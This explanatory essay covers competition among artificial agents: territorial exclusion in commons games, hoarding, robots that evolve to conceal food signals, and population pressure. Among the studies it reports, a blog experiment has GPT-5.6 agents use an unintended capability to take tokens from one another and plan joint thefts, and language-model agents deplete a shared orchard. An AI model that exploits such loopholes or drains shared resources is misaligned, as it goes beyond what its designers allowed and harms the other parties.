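"Possession" seems a better word than "property" for the tagger's hold on the corner. The corner was property in the economic sense, because the tagger had turned it into a private good and left apples to grow there that it would get later. But in law and everyday morality, an owner also has a claim that other people ought to respect, and nothing in the game corresponds to that. The neighbours stay away because they lose 25 steps if they cross the line, and a second agent with the power to tag could take the corner.

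Exclusion in the commons game harms the agents shut out, but it also serves some of the functions of property. Judged only by efficiency and sustainability, the mature phase is a success, so training a system on those two measures could reward the shooting as well as the harvest. A rule that assigned each agent a patch might protect the apples without any shooting.

Researchers have had to decide when removing another agent counts as bad behaviour. The peace measure treats every removal as a loss. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) instead counts it as defection to take the last apples or to zap an agent that has not defected, so zapping an overharvester is acceptable. In one of its games, five of the ten agents also have a wider beam. Its definition of defection treats a justified attack the same whichever beam the attacker has, although only an agent with the wider beam can easily hold a territory.

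### People in the same position

The commons game is modelled on laboratory experiments in which people moved figures around a screen to collect a resource that regrows, and were paid according to how much they collected. In *TURFS in the lab* (Janssen and Ostrom, 2008), participants played three rounds in which anyone could harvest anywhere. They quickly depleted the resource and kept doing so when they could not communicate, but worked out informal rules when they could talk. According to Perolat and colleagues, these rules often involved dividing the resource into separate territories.

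People and artificial agents both failed at first, and both sometimes ended up with territories. The people could agree on borders, but the artificial agents couldn't talk to each other and had to establish every border by force. An agreed border can also save people the work of patrolling it, at least while they trust each other.

In a related experiment, *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues (2008) let participants invest in changing the rules from open access to private property, and half of them did. Open access returned for the third round. Groups that had private property in the second round then made different decisions from groups that had not, even though the rules were again the same for everyone.

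The participants helped choose the conditions they experienced, so what looks like a training effect may have another cause. Groups that invested in property may have differed from the others from the start, and the experience of owning something may have had no effect. Randomly assigning the rules in the second round would show whether it did.

### Walls and shared rewards

Later researchers turned the commons game into a standard test with three maps. The Open map has no interior walls. The Closed map has two rooms full of apples with one entrance each, so one agent can guard a room. In the Partnership map, each room has two entrances, so guarding it takes two agents that can rely on each other.

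These maps form part of Melting Pot, a collection of games for testing how agents behave with unfamiliar partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) compares selfish agents, which learn from their own apples, with prosocial agents, which learn from the group's. With a learning algorithm called V-MPO, the average returns when agents played with others from their own training group were:

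| Map | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents | Agents acting at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 16.3 | 65.7 | 30.0 |
| Closed | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.3 |

On the open map, selfish agents collected about half as much as agents that had learned nothing, as in Perolat's tragedy phase. On the closed map, selfish agents did almost four times as well as prosocial ones. Two other algorithms gave results in the same direction on both maps. The obvious explanation is that a selfish agent has an owner's reason to save apples only if it has a door to guard. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) again found prosocial agents ahead on Open, and also on Partnership, where a selfish agent can't hold a room alone. These results are averages, so they don't show whether the apples on the closed map went to a few successful guards.

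In the SocialJax benchmark, by contrast, walls alone were not enough for selfish agents to do well. On its closed map, Guo and colleagues found that purely selfish agents earned 71, while agents that shared all their rewards earned 338. One possible reason is that all the agents used a single shared network in the main training runs, which may make it harder for some to become guards while others learn to stay away. In Melting Pot, each agent had its own network.

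Walls reduced how much agents needed to value apples eaten by others. When an apple eaten by another agent counted a quarter as much as one's own, returns rose only from 67 to 70 on the open map, but from 69 to 136 on Partnership and from 71 to 191 on Closed. Returns on the open map came close to their best only when agents valued every apple equally, whoever ate it. A barrier that makes other agents' apples harder to reach seems to partly substitute for valuing what those agents eat.

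Walls can slow the damage selfish agents do, even when no agent guards them. Guo's group mixed cooperative and selfish agents on each map and found that a single defector was enough to ruin the open orchard, because it ate the last apple in one patch after another. Ruining the closed map took more than one defector. A lone defector that has emptied one room there must find the entrance to the other before it can do more damage.

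All these agents practised on the maps where they were tested, so an agent that has learned to block one particular gate may have no general idea of how to hold a territory. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) studied how agents perform on unfamiliar maps in HarvestPatch, a six-player game with a beam and patches of different densities. They trained agents on anywhere from one to 10,000 computer-generated maps. Practising on more maps improved the harvest on unfamiliar ones but slightly reduced it on familiar ones. Because the study measured rewards, it is unclear whether the better agents had become better at sharing or at keeping others out.

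### Restraint without territory

Agents can gain a lot from restraint if they can manage it. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) includes a two-agent version of the orchard, in which each agent gets about 0.3 apples per step if both sometimes wait and neither shoots, but only about 0.06 if both strip the trees and stun each other. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) concludes from earlier work that groups of learning agents can't avoid ruining a commons without an extra mechanism, such as punishment or reputation.

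One such mechanism is changing what agents aim for. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) does this by building fairness into the training objective. In its experiments, the orchard at first ran out sooner as agents got better at picking, but later in training it lasted the full 500 steps. The curve has the same dip as Perolat's.

Reputation is another. In the main part of Wu's experiment, agents formed opinions of the neighbours they could see. They thought worse of an agent that ate one of the last two apples in view or shot somebody in good standing, but shooting an agent with a bad reputation carried no penalty. The average harvest rose above 110 apples per agent, more than double that of agents without reputations, and agents shot each other less. They still excluded others, but aimed more of that exclusion at agents that had broken the rules.

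This result is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers wrote the rules for good and bad conduct themselves and included each agent's reputation directly in its reward. At every step, a perfect reputation was worth as much as an apple, so the agents had a strong reason to behave well even if doing so never led to more fruit.

The results also depended on how widely agents shared their opinions of each other. Sharing them with the whole group produced the highest harvest and sustainability but lowered equality. Wu suggests that this was because an agent with a bad reputation became a target everywhere and had little chance to recover. Exclusion by reputation could therefore create inequality, as exclusion by walls did. Sharing opinions only with nearby agents kept most of the benefit without the inequality.

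Restraint is also easier to keep up when most of the group practises it. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), five copies of a trained agent shared the open Melting Pot orchard with two exploiters. The five copies averaged 1.63 on a scale where 0 is the score of a random agent and 1 is the score of a selfish agent trained for that situation. This was the best of ten training runs, so a typical run probably did worse.

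Language-model agents have had less success, even when their partners run the same model. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues put five agents at a time in an orchard with partly hidden rules, for five trials of up to 400 steps. Every team ate the last apple before a trial ended. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 lasted longest. After the first trial, one of the Opus agents told itself never to take the last three apples of a patch. From the third trial on, almost all the Opus agents concluded that holding back was pointless because the others would strip the trees anyway. When a single Opus agent played with four other models, it reached that conclusion sooner, and its harvest fell to the level of theirs.

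These agents could also fire a beam that sent a rival back to a starting point and froze it for 12 steps. In one of the mixed games, the Opus agent noted that zapping the worst offender once or twice had not stopped it. Perolat's agents removed each other for twice as long and had thousands of games to learn to hold a patch, whereas the language models had five trials. The language models' failure to hold territory is therefore weak evidence about whether they could do so with more practice or an entrance to guard.

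## Hoarding: when agents take more than they need

Hoarding means taking and holding more of a resource than an agent currently needs. It can't happen in Gathering or the commons game, because agents receive the reward as soon as they pick an apple. They can fight over apples or keep each other away from them, but they can't save one for later.

Biologists use "hoarding" as a neutral term. Daw, Beheim and Wascher (2025), in *Evolutionary drivers of caching behaviour in corvids*, define it as storing food, or occasionally objects, for later use, which would include a squirrel burying nuts for winter. Designers should worry about a narrower set of cases, which are easy to confuse with ordinary saving, overharvesting or exclusion.

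### Saving, overharvesting and exclusion

A prudent saver also holds more than it can use now, so whether a stock counts as savings or a hoard depends on what the agent will need later. Suppose an agent eats two apples a day and the orchard is about to close for three days. Six apples in its basket are savings, but thirty are a hoard unless the agent has reason to expect a closure of two weeks. An experimenter can't observe that expectation directly, but can make the supply reliable and track how many apples the agent keeps. If the agent is a saver, its stock should shrink once it has had time to learn that the closures have stopped.

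Agents overharvest when they take from a stock faster than it regrows, even if they use everything immediately and hoard nothing. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which four copies of a language model shared an energy reserve that refilled fastest when it was half full. Each agent needed 10 kWh a night and had 7.25 kWh of its own, so together they were 11 kWh short. An agent could draw on the reserve only to meet demand that its own battery had failed to cover, so it could not store any of that energy for later. At the slowest refill rate, the reserve could replace at most 9.17 kWh per round. The agents could have switched off some of their demand, but they effectively emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs at the standard, low level of reasoning effort. An empty reserve is therefore not enough to show that agents hoarded.

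Exclusion doesn't require a store either. The armed agent in Perolat and colleagues' orchard left its apples on the trees, so the others could have picked them if it had lost its beam. An agent with thirty apples in a private basket would still keep them without a beam.

### When a store is worth having

An agent can hoard only resources that last for a while, such as apples. It can't save unused processor time, although it can reserve future time and leave it idle. Storing is useful only if supply varies. Uncertainty gives an agent more reason to store, but a predictable shortage, such as winter, is reason enough. *Food Availability and Animal Space Use Both Determine Cache Density*, a study of red squirrels, describes hoarding as an adaptation to both periodic and unpredictable shortages.

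The owner must also be able to keep others from taking the store. Some animals put most of their food in one or a few larders and defend or hide them. Others scatter it over many small sites that they don't guard, which exposes it to more theft. Spacing the sites farther apart reduces theft but takes more energy.

In 1978, the biologists Malte Andersson and John Krebs stated this condition more exactly. In their model, hoarding evolves only if the hoarder is more likely than others to recover what it stored. In an invented example, five birds share a wood, and one stores a nut that is worth 10 to whichever bird eats it in winter. The hoarder loses 1 by storing it. If all five are equally likely to find the nut, each can expect 2 from it, but the hoarder is left with only 1, so its neighbours, which stored nothing, leave more offspring. If the hoarder is four times as likely as each neighbour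 to find the nut, it can expect 5 and is left with 4, while each neighbour can expect 1.25.

More generally, let *h* be the hoarder's chance of recovering an item, *o* the chance that any one neighbour finds it, *V* its value and *c* the cost of storing it. The hoarder does better than its neighbours when:

(h − o)V > c

A slight advantage in finding the nut is therefore not enough, because the advantage has to cover the cost of storing.

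Biologists have disputed whether the advantage is necessary. Brodin, Lundborg and Clark (2001), in *The Effect of Dominance on Food Hoarding*, cite a 1998 model by Smulders in which hoarding evolves without it. The example suggests how this could happen, because a hoarder with equal chances still ends up 1 better off than if it had stored nothing. It does worse only relative to its four neighbours, which matters less if its main competitors live in other flocks.

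The distinction matters for artificial agents too. Evolution within a single group favours agents that do better than their neighbours, but a Q-learner compares its own possible actions, so it could learn to store nuts even if every neighbour gained more from them than it did. In a group of more than ten, an equal share of the nut would be worth less than 1, and storing would fail on either comparison.

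Brodin and colleagues modeled two birds of different rank, where the dominant one can raid the other's stores. If hoarders are no better than thieves at finding what they stored, the dominant bird should store nothing and live partly by theft. If hoarders have a four-to-one advantage, it should store about 23,000 items in autumn and its subordinate about 32,000. Both should store more if they expect less food in winter. Wild willow tits do store more as conditions worsen, and subordinates store faster than dominants. But if the winter turns out harsher than expected, it is too late to store, and the dominant bird should spend more time raiding instead.

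In this model, expected shortages lead to storing and unexpected ones lead to theft. If learning agents worked the same way, their response to a shortage would depend on whether training had led them to expect it, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### Storing that causes the shortage

Agents can also bring about the shortage they are guarding against. Suppose an agent that runs short loses 10, and it can protect itself completely by storing one unit at a cost of 1. If the chance of a shortage is *p*, an agent without a store expects to lose 10*p*, so storing pays when *p* is above 0.1. Let the chance be 0.05 when nobody stores, and 0.2 when everybody does, because of all the units they withdraw. In a group large enough that one agent's unit hardly affects the supply, the expected costs are:

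| | Chance of shortage | Cost to an agent that stores | Cost to an agent that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody else stores** | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Everybody else stores** | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |

Both outcomes are stable. If nobody stores, an agent that starts storing loses 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.5. If everybody stores, an agent that stops avoids the loss of 1 but takes on an expected loss of 2. The group is better off when nobody stores, since each agent then loses 0.5 instead of 1, but no agent can bring that about alone. The game is a Stag Hunt in which agents may store out of fear that others will, but not out of greed, since an agent gains nothing by storing when the others don't.

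Each agent in the storing group passes the test for prudent saving, because storing one unit is a reasonable response to a risk of 0.2. But three quarters of that risk comes from the stores themselves, so a group can hoard even when each of its agents saves prudently.

If the risk rises in proportion to the number of agents storing, it passes 0.1 once a third of them do. A brief scare could then have lasting effects. If a breakdown temporarily raises the chance of shortage to 0.12, for example, every agent might start to store. After the repair, the chance is 0.2 because they are all storing, so they continue. They are responding only to their current situation, though an observer might conclude that the scare had taught them a habit. Moving one agent into a group that doesn't store, and letting it see the lower risk, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

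The bad outcome lasts only if storing keeps drawing on the supply. If agents fill their baskets once and stop, the extra risk may pass. It persists if the stores spoil or expire, as when agents reserve spare processor time every hour and let it lapse. A designer could prevent the bad outcome by adding enough supply to keep the risk at, say, 0.08 even if every agent stored. If the added supply only lowered the risk from 0.2 to 0.15, every agent would still have a reason to store.

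### What artificial agents have done

The best-known simulated hoards are in Sugarscape, a grid world that Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell described in their 1996 book *Growing Artificial Societies*. Each agent moves to the richest cell it can see, harvests the sugar, eats what its metabolism requires and keeps the rest. Agents differ in eyesight, metabolism and starting wealth, and the land has rich and barren regions. Wealth becomes very unequal as the agents accumulate sugar.

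Inequality can emerge even without those differences. In *Population and Inequality Dynamics in Simple Economies*, Stevenson (2021) gave every agent the same abilities and every cell the same capacity of four units. Agents that ate four units per cycle could never store anything, but those that ate three could store without limit, and substantial inequality emerged among them.

Wealth in these models is weak evidence of hoarding, because the programmer wrote the rule that makes agents harvest everything in a cell. The agents did not learn to take more than they needed and could not choose to leave some. How much they store can also depend on what they need it for. In one of Stevenson's runs, a parent had to use 40 units for each birth, and the population ended with 16,608 units in store. In another run with the same fertility settings but no such requirement, it ended with 646. Both runs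 used the same harvesting rule, though they differed in length.

Agents learned to keep a reserve of food in Fruit Market, a world of apple and banana farmers that Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) built for *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that goes 30 steps without eating loses 1 reward per step until it eats again. With this penalty, farmers learned to carry spare fruit of the kind they grew best. When the researchers removed the penalty, farmers had little reason to store fruit. They carried less than one item of each kind on average and hardly traded.

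That looks like prudent saving. Some agents in Fruit Market also became merchants when trees were scarce in their region, buying fruit where it was cheap and carrying it to where it was expensive. A merchant holds more fruit than it can eat, but it supplies other agents instead of depriving them, which an experimenter would miss by counting only the fruit each agent holds.

Learning agents have also given surplus away. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) describes the Trading Game, in which four agents gather fruit and greens and get the most reward by eating both. Agents with more of one food than they could ever eat sometimes dropped the extra, because keeping it brought no reward. In one training run, an agent regularly left greens for a rival that otherwise interfered with its trades with a third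 agent. This is only mild evidence against a general tendency to hoard, because the agents lost nothing by dropping surplus food and faced no future shortage in which it would have been useful.

Language models over-order in the Beer Game, an exercise in which a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory each order stock from the next stage up and pay for both excess stock and unfilled orders. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that orders became more erratic further up the chain, although customer demand followed a fixed distribution. Two kinds of reinforcement-learning agent showed the same pattern. Letting the language models see each other's inventories and backlogs reduced the variance of orders, from 31 to 14 on average in teams of GPT-5 agents.

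Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, found that a simple budget cap helped by blocking the very large orders that agents tried to place after running out of stock, which the researchers call panic buying. Panic buying resembles hoarding, but each supplier in the game has only one customer, so agents aren't competing for the same goods. Delays and poor forecasts are enough to explain the excess orders. If each supplier had several customers, sharing inventory data might backfire, since a buyer that sees its rivals stocking up has a reason to order more.

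Agents raced for a shared supply in an informal experiment from September 2026. In *The agents, they just want to talk*, the blogger snats gave five GPT-5.6 agents a budget of tokens, the small units of text a model produces, and told them to live as long as possible. They could withdraw more from a common pool, which they knew would refill, but not when. In one session, each agent began with 5,000 tokens and the pool with 2,000. The first agent to notice the pool rushed to claim the tokens, but the group later exchanged notes and tried to collaborate.

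In another session, each agent began with 2,000 tokens and had to sign its messages. An agent again emptied the pool. The agents then discovered that they could withdraw tokens from each other by name, which snats had mistakenly left possible. One agent took 1,750 tokens from another, and some agents used the public message file to plan joint thefts.

Until the thefts began, the race fit the conditions for hoarding quite well, because tokens could be stored, the refill was uncertain, and a withdrawn token seemed safe from the other agents. But the evidence is one person's blog post about a few sessions with a single model. The sessions differed in starting budget and in how the agents communicated, so the thefts can't be attributed to scarcity, and no session had a plentiful pool for comparison. The agents may also have just been following instructions. They were told to live as long as possible,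 and an agent with that goal can use any number of tokens, so no amount clearly exceeds its need.

### The missing experiment

There is much less direct evidence on hoarding than on aggression. The Gathering experiment varied the scarcity of resources and measured aggression, but none of the work on storage described here varies the risk of a shortage and measures how much agents hold beyond their likely future need.

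An orchard where agents can store apples in baskets would be enough for a first experiment. Researchers could vary how often the crop fails and whether agents can steal from each other's baskets, while keeping the average supply per agent fixed. They would also need to train a lone agent with the same supply and the same risk of crop failure. The amount it stored would show how much saving the risk justifies, and anything a similar agent stored beyond that in a group would be a response to the others.

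The researchers could start some groups with full baskets and others with empty ones to see whether both outcomes in the shortage example occur among learning agents. They could then test for a training effect by moving the agents to an orchard that never fails and checking whether the agents kept filling their baskets.

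## Robots that evolve to conceal food or to help one another

Agents can withhold information as well as food. An agent that reveals where food is may face more competition for it. Researchers in Lausanne studied this with simulated robots that searched for food and could shine a blue light. In their best-known experiment, robots evolved to keep the light off near food. In other versions, with food just as crowded, robots evolved to guide each other to it.

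### Ten robots and room for eight

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) placed groups of ten robots in a square arena three metres wide, with a food source near one corner and a poison source near the opposite one. Both sources gave off the same red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. It gained a point for each unit of time at the food and lost a point for each unit at the poison. Each group had ten trials, each lasting 1,200 time units, or one minute.

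The food never ran out, and a robot that found it could stay until the end of the trial, but space around the food was scarce. At most eight of the ten robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away. Shining the blue light carried no direct penalty.

Each robot's controller was a neural network with 11 inputs connected directly to three outputs. Eight inputs gave the amount of red and blue light in each quarter of the robot's view, two registered food and poison, and one was constant. Two outputs drove the tracks, and the third switched the light on or off. The strengths of the 33 connections were the robot's genes, and they stayed fixed throughout its life.

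After each generation, the researchers ranked all 1,000 robots across the 100 groups by their individual scores and kept the top 200. They recombined and mutated the genes of these robots to make 1,000 new ones, which they assigned to groups at random. They repeated this for 500 generations in 20 separate lines, each starting from random genes.

### How a random light became a cue

In a control experiment, the robots' lights came on at random half the time, whatever the robots did. The lights still carried information about where the food was, because as the robots got better at finding food and staying there, more of the lights were near it. If six robots are feeding and four are scattered around the arena, on average three lights shine at the food and two elsewhere. A robot that heads for the brightest patch of blue will tend to find the food sooner. After nine generations, the robots had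 evolved to approach blue light.

Biologists call this kind of accidental information a cue. To measure how much the light gave away, Mitri and colleagues ranked the four quarters of a searching robot's view from most to least blue, and recorded which rank contained the food. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of time the food spent in each rank, the information I is:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

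I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4

H is the uncertainty about where the food is. I is 0 when the food is equally likely to be in any rank and 1 when it is always in the same one. For example, I is about 0.12 if the food is in the bluest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the other three 16%.

### Going dark near the food

In the main experiment, the robots' genes controlled the light too. For the first three generations, robots still shone about half the time wherever they were. As more of them gathered at the food, the information in the light rose to a peak of 0.12 at generation 16.

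By then, the light was drawing robots to a food source that couldn't hold them all. A robot that shone while feeding might attract a rival that pushed it away. A robot whose genes kept its light off near food lost slightly less feeding time and was more likely to finish in the top 200. Its neighbours took longer to find the food, but they were no more closely related to it than the rest of the population, so their losses didn't make its genes less likely to spread.

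Robots began to shine less, especially near the food. The information in the light fell sharply between generations 16 and 46. After generation 52, robots were consistently less likely to shine near the food than near the poison.

Crowding is the obvious reason for the secrecy, but Mitri and colleagues didn't test this by repeating the experiment with a food source large enough for all ten robots. Ranking could also encourage secrecy, because a robot that guides a neighbour to the food may drop below that neighbour in the ranking, even if they never get in each other's way. This effect is probably small, since only nine of a robot's 999 competitors are in its group.

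### Why concealment stayed incomplete

Not all of the robots stopped shining near the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% never shone there, but 11.2% did so for more than half the time they spent near it.

Mitri and colleagues explain this with a feedback loop. Shining near food hurts a robot only if other robots respond to the light. While the light was a good indicator of food, robots that approached it did well, so attraction to blue light increased until generation 36. As the light became less informative, attraction weakened. Robots that shone near food then drew fewer rivals, so selection against shining weakened, while mutations kept producing robots that shone.

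A textbook approximation shows how mutation and selection can balance. Suppose mutations turn a share μ of dark robots into shining ones each generation, and shining reduces a robot's expected number of copies by a share s. As long as shining robots are rare, their share of the population settles at about μ/s. If μ is 0.002, about 2% of robots shine when s is 0.1, and about 10% when s is 0.02. But when more robots shine near food, light again shows where food is, so other robots benefit from approaching it and s rises, which leaves the population somewhere in between.

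The evidence for this loop is suggestive but not very strong. Selection against shining near food tended to be stronger when robots were more attracted to the light, but the average correlation was only 0.13, and it was significant in 11 of the 20 lines.

The researchers also reduced the rates of mutation and gene mixing a hundredfold from generation 250. By the end, robots emitted light for 8% of the time they spent at the food instead of 12%, as the explanation predicts. But the light still revealed about as much about the food's location as before. With fewer harmful mutations, the robots foraged better, so more of them were at the food emitting light.

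### Concealment or deception

Journalists described the result as lying. Yong (2009) explained the experiment well in *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, but the headline claimed too much, and Live Science's *Robots Learn to Lie* went further. The researchers themselves had called the behaviour of unrelated robots in the same arena deceptive two years earlier, in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007). After a closer analysis, Mitri (2009) concluded in her doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, that the robots had concealed information but had not evolved to deceive each other.

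In biology, behavior can count as deception without any intention to deceive. Great tits, for example, give false alarm calls that scare other birds away from crowded food sources. But these calls make birds react to a danger that isn't there, whereas a robot that turns off its light only gives other robots less information.

The lights away from the food are a better candidate for deception. Robots still shone near the poison, and on average others still approached blue light a little. If these lights worked as decoys, robots that approached blue light should have scored lower than those that avoided it, but robots with a slight attraction to it had the highest average score. Scores barely differed between mild avoidance and moderate attraction, and only the 2.3% of robots outside that range did clearly worse. So the light seems to have been a poor guide to the food, but approaching it did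 little to lower a robot's score.

The population changed over the generations while each robot's controller stayed the same, so "learn to lie" is also inaccurate in suggesting that individual robots learned. The controllers were too simple to represent what another robot believes. A robot's light came on whenever a weighted sum of its inputs was above zero, so a strong negative connection from the food sensor was enough to keep the light off at the food.

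### Equal crowding, different results

Crowding alone doesn't explain the secrecy. Floreano's team ran four versions of the experiment in 2007, all with room for only eight of the ten robots, and secrecy evolved in just one. The versions differed in whether groups consisted of unrelated robots or ten clones, and in whether the researchers selected the best 20% of individuals or every robot in the best 20% of groups. For comparison, they also evolved robots with their lights disabled.

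Robots with lights scored 7% to 17% higher on average than robots without them in three of the four versions. In the fourth, where unrelated robots were selected as individuals, robots with lights scored 4.7% lower.

In the other three versions, a robot's genes were more likely to survive if its neighbours did well. A robot that attracted its clones to the food might lose its place there, but the clone that took it carried the same genes. When researchers selected whole groups, a robot's genes survived only if its group did well, so guiding even an unrelated neighbour to the food could help those genes survive.

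Robots with a shared interest in communicating still evolved different meanings for the light. Among clones selected by group, 12 of the 20 lines evolved to shine near the food and approach blue light. The other eight shone near the poison, and in seven of these the robots avoided blue light. The lines that shone near the food scored about a third higher, but no line switched systems in the last 200 generations, because a robot that changed only where it shone, or only how it responded, would have done worse.

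With the lights disabled, unrelated robots selected by group were the worst foragers of the four kinds. Floreano and colleagues attribute this to group selection being less efficient, presumably because copying a whole group also copies its poor foragers.

In a later study, *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller tested the range between strangers and clones, evolving 30 lines of robots at each of five levels of relatedness. They put the robots in groups of eight, with room for only six at the food, and selected the best individuals. More closely related robots evolved to indicate the food more reliably with their lights. They also scored higher, although scores stopped improving once relatedness reached 0.75.

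The researchers repeated the experiment with robots that could not see blue light. Relatedness then made no detectable difference to the scores, so the earlier improvement probably came from the signals. The lights of these robots accidentally revealed the food's location. Lights were a less reliable guide to the food among unrelated robots that could see them, so concealment evolved only when rivals could use the information.

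How much the robots shone overall had no clear relationship with how closely related they were. Lines of clones that shone more scored higher, whereas lines of unrelated robots that shone more tended to score lower. An observer who only counted signals could therefore mistake a secretive group for a helpful one.

Living organisms show a similar pattern. *Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signaling* describes a selection experiment with bacteria that communicate by releasing chemicals. Signalling partly broke down when the bacteria in a group were less closely related.

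### Hamilton's rule

In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection should favour helping others at a cost to oneself. His rule is that such behaviour spreads when:

rb > c

Here c is the reproductive success the helper loses, b is the reproductive success the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely two individuals are to share genes than two members of the population picked at random. It is 1 for clones and 0 for strangers.

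Biologists find Hamilton's rule hard to test because they can rarely measure the costs and benefits. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) used simulated robots so that the researchers could set both. Groups of eight small robots pushed food items to a white wall. For each item a robot delivered, its controller determined whether the robot kept a reward worth c or gave it up so that the other seven could split a reward worth b.

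Suppose a robot gets 1 point for keeping an item, while sharing it gives the others 4 points between them. In one treatment, each group had seven clones and one unrelated robot. Six of the seven group-mates of each clone are copies of it, whereas the odd robot has no copies. Averaged over all eight robots, the chance that a given group-mate is a copy is:

r = (7 × 6/7 + 1 × 0) / 8 = 0.75

Sharing an item therefore gives copies of the robot's genes 0.75 × 4 = 3 points on average, and the robot gives up 1 point. Because 3 is greater than 1, sharing should spread.

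If r is 0.25 and a robot gets 3 points for keeping an item, sharing gives copies of its genes only 0.25 × 4 = 1 point, so keeping should spread. The group then earns 3 points instead of the 4 it would have earned from sharing. Evolution doesn't solve this social dilemma at this level of relatedness.

Waibel and colleagues tested five levels of relatedness (r) and five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b), with 20 populations for each combination. The robots evolved to share most of their food whenever r was greater than c/b, and to keep most of it when r was smaller. When the two were equal, neither choice had an advantage, and the amount of sharing varied widely between populations.

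This result strongly supports the rule, but the experiment's rewards suited it. The researchers fixed them so that an act of sharing was worth the same however many other robots shared. Many simple derivations of the rule also assume that genes have small, independent effects. The rule predicted which populations would share even though a mutation in these robots often had a large effect, and in nearly 60% of the cases tested its effect depended on another gene.

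The rule also helps to separate the roles of crowding and relatedness in the experiments with lights. Suppose a robot that shines its light while at the food loses 5 points in feeding time, and its neighbours gain 40 points in total. If r is 0, their gain does not benefit the robot's genes, so it should stay dark. If r is 0.25, their gain is worth 10 points to its genes, which is more than the 5 it loses, so it should shine. Now suppose a larger food source reduces the loss to 1 point. An unrelated robot still gains nothing by shining, so it should still evolve to stay dark, but more slowly.

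Waibel's results support this reasoning, since unrelated robots shared almost nothing even when the sharer gave up only a hundredth of what others gained. More room around the food might therefore make robots less secretive without making them help one another. The numbers for the lights are only a rough guide, because what a robot actually loses by shining its light depends on how many robots respond and how many are already feeding.

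### Whose success counts

In these experiments, whether robots concealed food or helped one another depended on whose success allowed their genes to spread. The robots whose success mattered did not have to be relatives. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes a task with two kinds of token. A single robot could push a small token and earn 1 point for itself. A large token took at least two robots to move but earned 1 point for each of the ten robots in the group.

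With only large tokens, robots in all 20 lines evolved to work together to push them, since they had no other way to score. With both kinds, unrelated robots specialised in small tokens, which were easier to move and earned the pusher just as much. Clones mostly pushed large tokens, even though each could have done better for itself with small ones. Having a selfish alternative was enough to turn pushing a large token from cooperation, which also benefits the helper, into altruism, which leaves the helper worse off.

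*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016) found a similar split between unrelated pairs and clones in a different foraging task. In all ten populations of unrelated pairs, the robots evolved to forage efficiently but rarely helped each other. They helped less often than they would have by chance, so they were actively avoiding helping. Paired clones evolved to help often.

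For agents that learn from rewards, the closest equivalent to relatedness is how much one agent's reward depends on another's success. Identical controllers aren't enough, since agents in the SocialJax orchards shared a single network but did badly when each was rewarded only for the apples it ate itself. When a cloned robot helps its copies, they leave more descendants with the same genes. But ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent no credit for helping another copy of its network unless the designer includes the other agent's success in its reward.

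Winfield (2024) points out in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* that these experiments resemble animal breeding more than natural selection, because the researcher decides what counts as success. That limits what the experiments can show about nature, but it is less of a problem for studying artificial agents, whose designers also choose what to reward.

His other main concern, that the robots evolve in very sparse arenas, is more serious. Floreano and Keller similarly warn that evolved robots may rely on quirks of their environment and do badly elsewhere. The robots with lights had no sensor for how much room was left at the food, so those that evolved to stay dark at a crowded source would probably stay dark at one with room for everybody. None of these studies tested this.

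## Population pressure: competition when success breeds more agents

In most of the experiments described so far, the experimenter set the number of agents. The robots in the Lausanne arena, for example, always came from a population of 1,000, however well they fed. If well-fed agents can reproduce, their success adds more agents, which compete with them for the same food. The same would happen if a company started more copies of an AI agent whenever the existing copies made money.

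### Plenty that doesn't last

The carrying capacity of an environment is the number of agents it can support in the long run. (How many agents a service can handle at one moment is a separate matter, to do with congestion.) An orchard that yields 120 apples a day has a carrying capacity of 60 if each agent needs two apples a day. Modellers often write the limit straight into the birth rate, as *From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (2026) does:

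birth rate = f(1 − N/K)

The birth rate per agent is f(1 − N/K), where N is the current number of agents, K is the carrying capacity, and f is the birth rate without crowding. If f is 0.2 births per agent per day and K is 60, the rate is 0.15 with 15 agents and 0.05 with 45. If one agent in twenty dies each day, births equal deaths at 45 agents and the population stops growing.

Suppose the orchard's yield doubles to 240 apples. The original 60 agents get four apples each, but they also reproduce faster, and once there are 120 agents, each is back to two. Similarly, if the agents learn to waste fewer apples, the orchard ends up with more agents that are no better fed. So a plentiful training environment will not stay plentiful for long if its agents reproduce, unless something other than food limits their numbers.

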